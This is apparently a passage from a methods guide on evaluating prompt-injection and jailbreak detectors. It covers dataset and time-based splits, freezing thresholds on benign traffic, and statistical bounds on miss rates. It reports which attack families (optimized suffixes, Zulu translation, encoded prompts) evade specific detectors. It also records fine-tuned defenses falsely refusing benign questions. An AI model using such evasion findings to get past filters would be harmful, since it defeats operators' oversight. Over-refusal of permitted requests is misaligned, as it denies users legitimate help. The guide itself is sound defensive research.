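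AgentDojo, which hides attacks in the tool output of simulated AI agents, was the hardest dataset to transfer to. AttnDA's AUC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when it was trained on that dataset and at most 0.65 when it was trained on any other. In one model that Kawasaki and Lee examined closely, nearly every attention head attended less to the user's instruction during attacks from two of the other datasets, but about 42% of the heads attended to it more during AgentDojo attacks. A detector trained on other datasets had therefore learned a pattern that partly reversed on AgentDojo.

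Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples and 16 benign InjecAgent prompts, so AttnDA's lead over Attention Tracker on other datasets could be chance. The classifier's drop from 0.94 to 0.58 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

### Several kinds of unfamiliar data

The best detector can also change with the kind of unfamiliar data. For *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the researchers trained detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets and chose each threshold on validation prompts from the same sources. They then tested the detectors, with thresholds frozen, on three withheld collections:

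- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca
- 339 injections and 339 benign prompts from NotInject, which contain typical attack words
- 1,993 attacks and 1,993 benign prompts from Qualifire

The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts, over three resampled training sets.

| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
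|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Sentence meaning plus rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The simplest detector, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, was the worst of these on familiar sources and the best on the collection with NotInject. The researchers think the injections in that collection contain words that are unusually strong signs of an injection. An operator choosing by the first column would have picked RoBERTa, which came last on that collection.

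However, two of the three collections take their attacks from one dataset and their benign prompts from another. Both change at once, so a low score could come from unfamiliar attacks, unfamiliar benign prompts or both.

### Is it the type or the dataset?

Fomin repeated the LODO experiment on Llama-3.1-8B but withheld whole categories, such as every dataset of indirect injections. The table shows accuracy.

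| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Withholding a category made the test harder overall, but most of the difference came from harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so training on one helps with the other. Results on jailbreaks hardly changed. That category contains only two datasets, and at least two of the mixed datasets, which Fomin lists separately, also contain jailbreaks. If those stayed in training, the probe still trained on jailbreaks when the category was withheld.

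Fomin notes that results vary more between datasets in a category than between categories, and takes this as support for withholding datasets. But the datasets in a category often contain different attack types. One of the two jailbreak datasets is multilingual. InjecAgent puts its injections in tool output, while LLMail-Inject puts them in emails. Withholding InjecAgent therefore removes both a source and an entry channel, and the result can't show which one mattered.

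An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the attack type must withhold that type from every source while keeping those sources' other prompts in training. Isolating the effect of the source requires withholding one dataset while keeping its attack types in training through other datasets. The iris study came close to doing both with textured contact lenses. One detector could not recognise the lenses when every dataset of them was missing from training, but could when only one was missing.

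A crossed design measures both effects with one detector. The evaluator picks a type and a source, then removes from training every prompt that belongs to either. The remaining prompts supply the training data and a reserved test set of familiar attacks. Suppose the evaluator withholds encoded attacks and everything from a customer-service application, and gets these APCERs:

| | Familiar sources | Customer-service application |
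|---|---|---|
| Familiar attack types | 5% | 15% |
| Encoded attacks | 30% | 60% |

The new source alone adds 10 percentage points and the new type alone adds 25. Together they add 55, so the detector does 20 points worse on the combination than the separate effects would suggest. If encoded attacks had existed only in the customer-service data, a LODO test would have combined these effects into a single figure for the source.

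The design requires every attack type to appear in several sources, and every source to have its own benign prompts. Public datasets rarely meet these conditions. An evaluator could instead ask separate teams to write attacks of every type for different applications, along with ordinary requests. Five types and four sources would require 20 training runs, which take very little compute for a probe but a lot for a large model.

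Some benchmarks already vary the attacks and the source of the data separately. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) puts three kinds of attack into tool output from AgentDojo, then five other kinds into output from the same benchmark. Another test set uses tool output from τ-bench, a different benchmark for AI agents. Shire and Kim likewise keep prompts from a new domain separate from prompts with a new structure.

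### Training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones

An operator can only train on attacks that already exist, but a random or LODO split may put attacks from 2026 in the training data and attacks from 2023 in the test set. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, calls this temporal bias and argues that any claim about future performance requires splitting the data by time.

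In a time-ordered test, the evaluator picks a cutoff date, uses earlier prompts to train the detector and set its threshold, and tests it on later ones. Benign prompts need dates too, because what people ask chatbots also changes. Reporting errors month by month shows how quickly the detector deteriorates.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a test of later attacks from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

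They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels for that week's prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one, and did as well as a version retrained on correct labels. This retraining works only if attacks change slowly enough for the old detector to label most of the new ones correctly.

Most of the attacks in this dataset changed slowly, partly because of how Piet and colleagues built it. About 3,000 of them come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or rapidly growing support, and inserted different harmful requests. A template popular in the first month could therefore keep appearing in the test. The 5.5% miss rate is a reasonable estimate for a mix of old and new attacks, but the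 rate on new templates alone could be much higher. Reporting results for old and new templates separately would show whether it is.

The weekly retrained detector also caught 12% of jailbreaks from GCG and 9% of those from AutoDAN, two automated tools absent from the dataset. A second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 59% and 40%, respectively. GCG first appeared in 2023, during the period the dataset covers, but was missing because the dataset was limited to jailbreaks written by people. A time-ordered test therefore misses any new attacks that its sources didn't collect.

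The source problem also affects this test, because nearly all the jailbreaks come from two collections and the benign prompts come from a third, WildChat. The detector could have learned to recognise WildChat prompts, which would help it in every month of the test and make the decline look smaller.

A single cutoff may also fall just before an unusually quiet or busy period. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of web addresses generated by malware, avoided this by training detectors on data from different years and testing each on later years. Misses rose sharply as the gap between training and testing grew, and even detectors trained on 2023 data deteriorated within a year or two.

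In newer work on prompts, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production detector that its developers updated six times, and provides test sets for three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful request that emerged during that period. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) addresses how to detect when jailbreaks start arriving from an unfamiliar source.

Even when an evaluator carefully splits attacks by date, the base model's pretraining data can include the test attacks. Piet and colleagues built their detector on Llama-3.2-3B, which came out in 2024, so its pretraining text could include jailbreaks that people posted throughout 2023. To rule this out, an evaluator has to set the split date after the pretraining data ends, and then wait for enough new attacks to appear.

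## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Withholding attacks from training, whether by type, dataset or date, achieves little if the evaluator then uses those attacks to choose the threshold. An operator facing a new attack would not have had examples of it when setting the threshold.

### A threshold chosen too late

Suppose a company uses one detector for office chat and coding help. It withholds role-play and encoded attacks from training, then tests the detector on role-play attacks in chat and encoded attacks in coding help.

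| Test prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Benign, chat | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| Benign, coding help | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.30, 0.65, 0.70 |
| Role-play attacks, chat | 0.45, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 |
| Encoded attacks, coding help | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

The company accepts false alarms on 5% of benign prompts and has already set the threshold at 0.68 using separate benign prompts. The next table compares that threshold with two that an evaluator could choose after seeing the test scores.

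| Choice of threshold | Role-play missed | Encoded missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68, set before the test | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.35, the fewest errors on the test set | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.35 for chat, 0.72 for coding help | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 |

Only the first row shows what would happen if both attack types appeared after launch. The last row looks perfect because the evaluator fitted each threshold to the attacks in that dataset.

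Separate thresholds can be legitimate. The company knows which application a prompt came from, so it could set the chat threshold using only benign chat prompts. If it allowed one false alarm in ten benign chat prompts, the threshold would fall between 0.20 and 0.25, and the detector would catch every role-play attack. But live prompts are not labelled by benchmark dataset, so a company usually could not apply a separate threshold for each dataset in deployment.

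The company would not have seen the problem from the summary measures either. The AUC is 0.90 for the role-play attacks and 0.95 for all ten attacks, and the equal error rate for all ten is 10%. Two benign coding prompts score higher than every role-play attack. They hardly affect the AUC, but to allow only one false alarm in 20, the company has to set the threshold above one of them, and therefore above all the role-play attacks.

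### How many false alarms an operator can afford

Attacks are usually a tiny share of traffic, so even a low BPCER can produce far more false alarms than detections. Suppose an application receives a million prompts, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a BPCER of 1% and an APCER of 10%. The detector catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so about one alarm in 112 is an actual attack. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be actual attacks.

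If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − APCER) ÷ [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π) × BPCER]

Cutting the BPCER to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and cutting it to 0.01% would leave about 100. With either change, the detector would usually miss more attacks. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that caught 65.3% of prompt injections at a BPCER of 0.1%, while Meta's PromptGuard caught 9.4%. Their detector had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same benchmark. Even so, in the example above it would catch about 65 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

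The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. A thousand extra checks by a second model may cost very little, but a thousand blocked customers or a thousand cases for a human analyst may be too many.

### Setting the threshold from benign traffic

1. Choose the allowed BPCER from the expected traffic and the cost of a false alarm.
2. Collect benign prompts like those the detector will receive, and keep them separate from the training and test data. Check the highest-scoring ones by hand, since real traffic may contain unlabelled attacks.
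3. Set the threshold so that the detector flags only the allowed share of these prompts, and freeze it.
4. Measure the BPCER again on other benign prompts, then report it with the APCER for each withheld type.

For an allowed BPCER of α and a set C of benign prompts, the threshold is

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here s(x) is the score of prompt x, and a share 1 − α of the prompts score at or below Q₁₋α. With 1,000 prompts and an α of 1%, ten prompts score above the threshold. Liu and colleagues also fixed a threshold before testing on withheld face attacks, but they did not set it to give a chosen false-alarm rate.

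*Confidently Wrong* applies this rule to three published detectors. It sets each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts from one dataset, then uses the same threshold on other attacks, including injections inside documents. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors also gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of no more than about 1%, so an operator who trusted the scores would have had no reason to review those prompts.

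With few benign prompts, the threshold depends on a handful of scores. In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allowed at most 1% false alarms on 100 benign queries, so a single query could decide the threshold. On other queries for the same applications, their detector's BPCER ranged from 0.34% to 3.67%. The gap was much larger for one version of the detector in *SALLIE* (2026), which had a BPCER of 6% on text although its developers had required at most 0.1% on their validation data.

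The benign prompts must also resemble the traffic the detector will process in use. *PIShield* (2025) found that several detectors raised extremely many false alarms on long documents, so short questions are a poor basis for setting the threshold for a document assistant. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer, whose detector processes only that application's prompts, from a model provider, whose detector also processes vast numbers of ordinary chats. They treat those chats as free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. That assumption would not hold for a detector that must also catch jailbreaks.

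Goehausen and Sousa, evaluating their own company's product, used a single threshold for 16 datasets and capped the pooled BPCER at 1%. This avoids tuning for each dataset, but BPCER was still 2.7% on one benign dataset and 1.4% on another. They also chose the threshold using labelled attacks and did not withhold attack types in their main test, so the result does not show how the threshold would work on unseen types.

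### Twelve jailbreak families at a fixed false-alarm rate

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tests how well thresholds set on one kind of benign prompt work on another, and what detectors catch once the threshold is right. It runs four detectors that read a model's internal computations on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compares them with a simple filter that flags improbable text.

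The twelve jailbreak families include attacks with optimized suffixes, translation into Zulu, requests split into parts, and persuasive rewording. They are less varied than the number suggests, since three families are the same persuasion method run with different language models. The benign prompts come from four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Curated instructions | Sets the threshold in the usual way |
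| ToxicChat | Prompts from real users | Main stand-in for deployment traffic |
| WildChat | Prompts from real users | Independent check on ToxicChat |
| OR-Bench | Benign prompts that are hard to classify | Additional control |

Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts. One of the detectors, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold with equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the small number of Dolly prompts does not explain the higher rates. MTK also uses other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, so it probably scores Dolly prompts as unusually safe.

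Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate close to 5%, but the defenses then missed many more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's mean APCER rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. Much of its earlier success had come from a threshold that also flagged almost a quarter of ToxicChat's benign prompts.

The next table shows MTK's AUC and APCER for five of the families, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ToxicChat prompts.

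| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus suffix) | 0.942, 88.6% | 0.918, 99.8% | 0.981, 0.0% | 0.850, 97.4% |
| Zulu translation | 0.902, 96.6% | 0.975, 24.8% | 0.958, 31.2% | 0.866, 89.2% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969, 6.4% | 0.984, 4.4% | 0.925, 89.2% | 0.961, 25.6% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 0.922, 41.6% | 0.960, 13.8% | 0.928, 87.6% | 0.957, 21.2% |
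| PAIR (rewriting by a model) | 0.936, 23.2% | 0.956, 17.2% | 0.977, 9.4% | 0.939, 27.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK missed 499 of 500 SAA attacks despite an AUC of 0.918. On Llama-2, raising the BPCER from 5.4% to 7.6% would have lifted SAA detection from 11.4% to 100%. Most of those attacks scored just below the threshold, as the role-play attacks did in the invented example. An operator could not have known that a slightly lower threshold would help, and a different sample of benign prompts might have set the threshold below those scores.

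The published SAA attacks nearly all make the same request, so 500 of them are more like repeated samples of one attack than 500 different attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built SAA-850, which puts 850 different requests into the same template, each with one of the published suffixes. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the failure was not limited to one request. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. SAA-850 uses only one template, so it does not show how MTK would handle others.

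The other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model, there was at least one sizeable attack family on which the detector had an AUC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. The simple text filter caught every SAA attack on three of the four models but did badly on fluent attacks.

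Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector can make it worse at catching other attacks. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with SAA-style prompts and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates a detector for a new attack therefore needs to retest the old types at the same BPCER.

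These attacks were all published ones that nobody had adapted to the detectors. ToxicChat and WildChat also only approximate any particular operator's traffic, and some detectors ran in modified versions, so the results cannot be used to rank the detectors. They are still strong evidence that a detector with a high AUC can fail almost completely on one attack type.

### Over-defense

A detector can meet its allowed BPCER on ordinary traffic and still repeatedly block people who use certain words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls it over-defense when a detector labels benign text as malicious because it contains words common in attacks. One of the paper's examples is "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

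NotInject is a set of 339 benign prompts for measuring false alarms triggered by words typical of attacks. The candidate words ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in benign text, and a language model and three human reviewers helped remove unsuitable ones. The model then wrote benign sentences around the remaining words, and people checked the results. A third of the prompts contain one trigger word, a third two, and a third three.

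The table converts some of the 2024 results into error rates.

| Detector | NotInject flagged | Other benign prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) renamed in *PIGuard*. After training a first version, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 benign prompts containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with those prompts in the training data.

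This cut false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and also slightly reduced missed attacks. Part of the original problem came from an earlier attempt to improve the training data by adding 435 attacks in less common formats, such as tables and log files, which had raised false alarms from 24.8% to 35.7%. As with Akhi's encoded prompts, adding attacks without harmless counterparts made the detector flag more benign text.

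The retraining works, but a detector that flags 14.3% of other benign prompts is far from usable at the traffic levels in the base-rate example. These figures also come from different operating points, so the table does not show which detector misses the fewest attacks at the same BPCER. Few real prompts contain as many trigger words as those in NotInject, so it is best used as a second false-alarm test and reported separately from the BPCER on ordinary traffic.

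### Shortcuts in fine-tuned defenses

Models fine-tuned to resist attacks can learn similar shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two such defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama-3 and Mistral, along with five separate detectors. They used three diagnostic datasets, containing only benign prompts, to test for unwarranted reactions to a prompt's position, words and topic.

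To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted a question as refused if they could find no answer to it. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second question was in a separate data field, where StruQ trains models to give instructions less authority. Mistral had both questions in the same field, though, and with SecAlign it refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. Without a defense, it refused fewer than 3% of either.

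Trigger words clearly raise false refusals, but the paper overstates the effect of a single one when it reports that inserting one token raises them by up to 50%. The largest increase in its results is for Lakera Guard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary benign prompts and 58.5% of the NotInject prompts with three trigger words. This compares different prompts, and three words instead of one. When the researchers removed the trigger words from the same NotInject prompts, Lakera Guard's rate fell by only 10.9 points. The falls ranged from 0.9 points to 30.1 points, the largest being for ProtectAI v2.

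Lakera Guard's 58.5% false alarm rate also cannot come from the same version and settings that Li and Liu tested in 2024. That is about 66 false alarms on 113 of the prompts, but the 2024 test found only about 42 on all 339. A commercial detector can change without notice, so an evaluator should record its version, settings and test date.

The third dataset consists of science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, which differ from the defenses' training data. Li and colleagues report accuracy drops of up to 40% on unfamiliar topics. In their averages over the three benchmarks, the largest drop is 18.8 percentage points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama-3 with StruQ. They did not test the defended models on familiar topics, so fine-tuning may have reduced accuracy on familiar topics too. To find out, researchers would need to test models with and without the defense on benign tasks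 of similar difficulty from inside and outside the training topics.

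## How many attack types and prompts a claim needs

An APCER is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and an average over attack types is also an estimate from a sample of types. Writing more prompts of the same types makes each APCER more precise but provides little information about types outside the test.

In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) ran 250 prompt injections, 25 from each of ten categories, against the input filter of a simulated email assistant. Wang reports attack success rates, but counts an attack as successful once it passes the filter, so the figures are APCERs. At its strongest setting, the filter missed 91 of the 250 attacks, or 36.4%. Miss rates by category ranged from 12% for role impersonation to 76% for obfuscation.

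The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. If the 250 prompts were independent draws from a single pool, the standard error of the 36.4% would be 3.0 percentage points. Treating the ten categories as the sample doubles it to 6.0 points, because the categories differ so much. For k types with n prompts each,

variance of the mean = B/k + W/(kn)

Here B is the variance of the true rates between types, W is the average variance between prompts of the same type, and the standard error is the square root of the total. Using unlimited prompts in each of the ten categories would remove only the second term and reduce the standard error from 6.0 to about 5.3 points. Adding ten categories of 25 prompts each would reduce it to about 4.3 points, if they varied as much as the first ten.

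Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance the same way one level down, between the questions in a benchmark and a model's repeated answers to each question. Asking each question more times reduces only the noise in the answers, which in Miller's example removes at most two-thirds of the variance.

### What zero misses can show

Suppose a detector's true APCER on some type is p, and the n test prompts are independent draws from that type. The chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

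(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts, all caught | Upper bound on APCER |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that caught all 25 prompts in an AttackEval category could therefore still miss up to about 11% of such attacks. The deepset detector caught all eight attacks in other languages in Akhi's test set, which corresponds to the first row. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the bound for 25 prompts to 14%.

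The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here because the standard error is zero when there are no misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that both these intervals and bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were usually too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that works well in small samples.

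For AttackEval, the Wilson interval for the filter's miss rate runs from 4% to 30% on role impersonation and from 57% to 89% on obfuscation, so the filter is clearly worse at catching obfuscation. But 25 prompts per attack type are too few for finer comparisons. Wang reports that the miss rate on obfuscation rose from 72% to 76%, a difference of one prompt, when the filter gained a check of the prompt's intent, and attributes the rise to a blind spot for encoded text. If the new check was added to the old ones, as Wang describes, it could not have let more attacks through, so the rise is probably noise.

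### Prompts from the same template

The bound assumes independent prompts. If 25 prompts come from five templates, a detector that recognises one template may catch all five of its prompts for the same reason. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 25 prompts are equivalent to about eight independent prompts, and the upper bound on the miss rate after zero misses rises from 11% to 30%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to five, and the bound is 45%. We cannot estimate ρ from a test with no misses, so the cautious choice is to count templates instead of prompts.

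When there are some misses, the evaluator can resample by template:

1. Draw templates at random with replacement, as many as the test contains.
2. Keep every prompt from each template drawn, and count a template twice if it comes up twice.
3. Calculate the APCER, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose a test set has ten prompts from each of ten templates, and a detector misses every prompt from two templates and catches all the rest. Its APCER is 20%. Resampling single prompts gives an interval of about 12% to 28%, while resampling templates gives 0% to 50%. The lower end of 0% can't be right, since the detector did miss attacks, so resampling templates is a rough method with so few of them. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the minimum for standard cluster corrections. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered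 data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

Ignoring clusters can greatly understate the standard error, even in large tests. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage was three times the naive one. Liu and colleagues count each video frame as a separate test sample, although all the frames of a video show the same attack. SiW-M has only about 74 attack videos per type, so the number of frames greatly overstates the evidence behind each APCER.

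Testing one template can also understate what an attacker can do with several. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the jailbreak tool PAIR with three templates against Mistral-7B. The best template had a success rate of 69%, but together the three covered 88%.

Evaluators can make these corrections only if they keep the result for every prompt, along with its template and request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises researchers without such records to describe the differences they saw and not to claim that those differences are significant or generalize. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found statistical tests for this kind of variation in only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it reviewed.

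### From 13 types to the next one

On SiW-M, the mean APCER over 13 withheld types was 17.1%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Treating the types as a random sample gives a standard error of 23.3 ÷ √13, or about 6.5 points. The 95% interval for the mean is then 17.1 ± 2.18 × 6.5, or roughly 3% to 31%. (The multiplier is 2.18 instead of 1.96 because 13 types give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.)

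That interval is for the average APCER over all types, and it does little to predict the APCER of any single new type. Seven of the 13 tested types lie outside it, five below and two above. With thousands of types the interval would be very narrow, but the next type could still have an APCER of 0% or 70%.

Ranking the attack types gives a better prediction. If the next type is as likely as any of the 13 to be the hardest, it has a 1 in 14 chance of being harder than all of them. There should therefore be about a 93% chance that its APCER is no higher than 73.2%, the highest in the test. Raising that chance to 95% takes 19 types, and the prediction may still be too weak to be useful.

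Statisticians have extended this reasoning to groups of observations. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) and *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) give methods for predicting an observation from a group absent from the data, such as a child from a new classroom. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also covers new groups with a few available observations, such as a new attack type after an operator has collected the first examples. These methods all require the new group to come from the same process as the old ones, which is doubtful for attacks.

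### When the defense passes on every type

The zero-miss bound also applies to attack types. The evaluator first decides what counts as success on a type, such as an APCER below 5%. If the defense succeeds on all k types tested, and the types were drawn independently at random, then with 95% confidence the share of types on which it would fail is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Types, all passed | Share of types that could still defeat the defense |
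|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |

AdvGuard's near-perfect results on four withheld attack families are strong evidence that it works against those four. But even if the four had been a random sample, the results would not rule out that about half of all attack families can defeat it.

The same approach works when there are failures. If we say a type defeats a face detector when the detector misses more than half of its attacks, then two of the 13 types (15%) defeated Liu and colleagues' method. The upper bound on the share of types that defeat it is about 41%, because at that share there would be only a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer failures among 13 types.

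To claim that no more than about 5% of attack types have an APCER above 5%, an evaluator needs roughly 59 types with 59 independent prompts each, or 3,481 prompts in all, and the defense must miss none of them. Allowing one miss on a type raises the number of prompts needed for that type to 93.

### Why attack types are not random draws

These bounds assume that the attack types are independent random draws from a fixed population. Leave-one-attack-out tests violate this assumption because their detectors train on overlapping data. With 13 types, any two runs share 11 of their 12 training types, so a flaw in the data for one type can affect 12 of the 13 results.

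Related attack types reduce the effective sample size further. Wang puts the ten AttackEval categories into three groups. If a defense always passed or failed every category in a group together, success on all ten would count as only three independent results, and the bound would rise from 26% to 63%. But obfuscation and role impersonation, the categories with the highest and lowest miss rates, are in the same group. Belonging to the same group therefore does not prove that results are correlated, and evaluators have to check the data.

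Evaluators also don't pick types at random, since they tend to use published attacks that are easy to reproduce. Attackers, too, use some types more than others. In the red-team exercise in *Guarding the Guardrails*, 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios, although another family had the highest success rate. So a 5% bound on the share of types that work doesn't limit the share of attacks that work. If one type in a hundred works and attackers find it, it could soon account for most of the attacks an operator sees.

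ISO/IEC doubts that a representative set of species exists, and that doubt applies at least as strongly to prompt attacks. Evaluators can still use the bounds to reject claims, because if four attack types would prove little even under ideal sampling, they prove less under the sampling evaluators actually do.

### Estimating how many attacks are of unseen types

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how much they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next individual belongs to a species absent from the sample:

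chance of a new species ≈ species seen exactly once ÷ individuals in the sample

Suppose an operator has a log of 200 attacks, and 12 types appear exactly once. If the operator removes one attack at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other 199 is 12/200, or 6%. The estimated chance that the next attack will be of a type not in the log is also 6%.

The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the estimate's error for independent samples. With 95% confidence, the error is at most about 36 percentage points for 200 attacks and 5 points for 10,000. Typical errors should be smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

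*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied such estimators to fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer favours inputs related to earlier discoveries, so its samples are not independent, but the estimates still improved as testing continued. One version of the framework lets an input belong to several species, which would suit prompts that combine techniques. The estimates apply only to the fuzzer's own way of generating inputs. An automated red team could use them to decide when to stop, but they would not measure how likely a human attacker is to find something new.

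The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) adapts Good–Turing to estimate how much of a system's use falls in categories with too little data. Dividing 14 physical activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 observed categories from the same recordings, and more of the data fell into categories with too few examples. Splitting encoded attacks by cipher would have the same effect. Inconsistent names also add false singletons. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found the attack GCG under 29 names in 376 papers.

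In the survey by Iyer and colleagues, 18.4% of 6,366 mentions of attacks in the literature were of attacks introduced by the paper that mentioned them, rising to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. Iyer and colleagues infer that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy. But the 1,173 new attacks and all the older ones fill only 401 categories, so most of the new attacks must be variants within a category. The rate in papers also can't be used to estimate the rate in traffic, because researchers have a reason to publish new attacks, while ordinary attackers can reuse old ones.

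Chat logs come closer to what Good–Turing estimation requires. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics from two collections of conversations, then grouped similar tactics. One collection gave 2,526 groups, the other 3,903, and the two together 5,688, which implies that they shared about 741. Most groups in each collection were therefore absent from the other. However, the shared groups may include the most common tactics and so account for most attacks, and a looser similarity threshold would merge many of the remaining groups.

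An operator using Good–Turing should have people review a random sample of traffic and count the attack types in it. A log of the detector's alarms would leave out the attacks it missed, which are the most likely to be new. Even a good estimate gives only the chance that an attack is of a new type. Tests on withheld types address whether the detector would catch it.

### Which figure to report

With a dozen or so attack types, the full list of APCERs fits in a small table, so there is little reason to omit it. Each row needs the number of prompts, the number of templates, and an interval for the APCER.

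The APCER of the worst type is the best headline figure when an attacker can freely choose the attack type, but it is likely to be too high when each type has few prompts. If every type in a test like AttackEval had a true APCER of 10%, there would be about a 64% chance of measuring 20% or more on at least one of the ten. Retesting the worst type on new prompts corrects for this.

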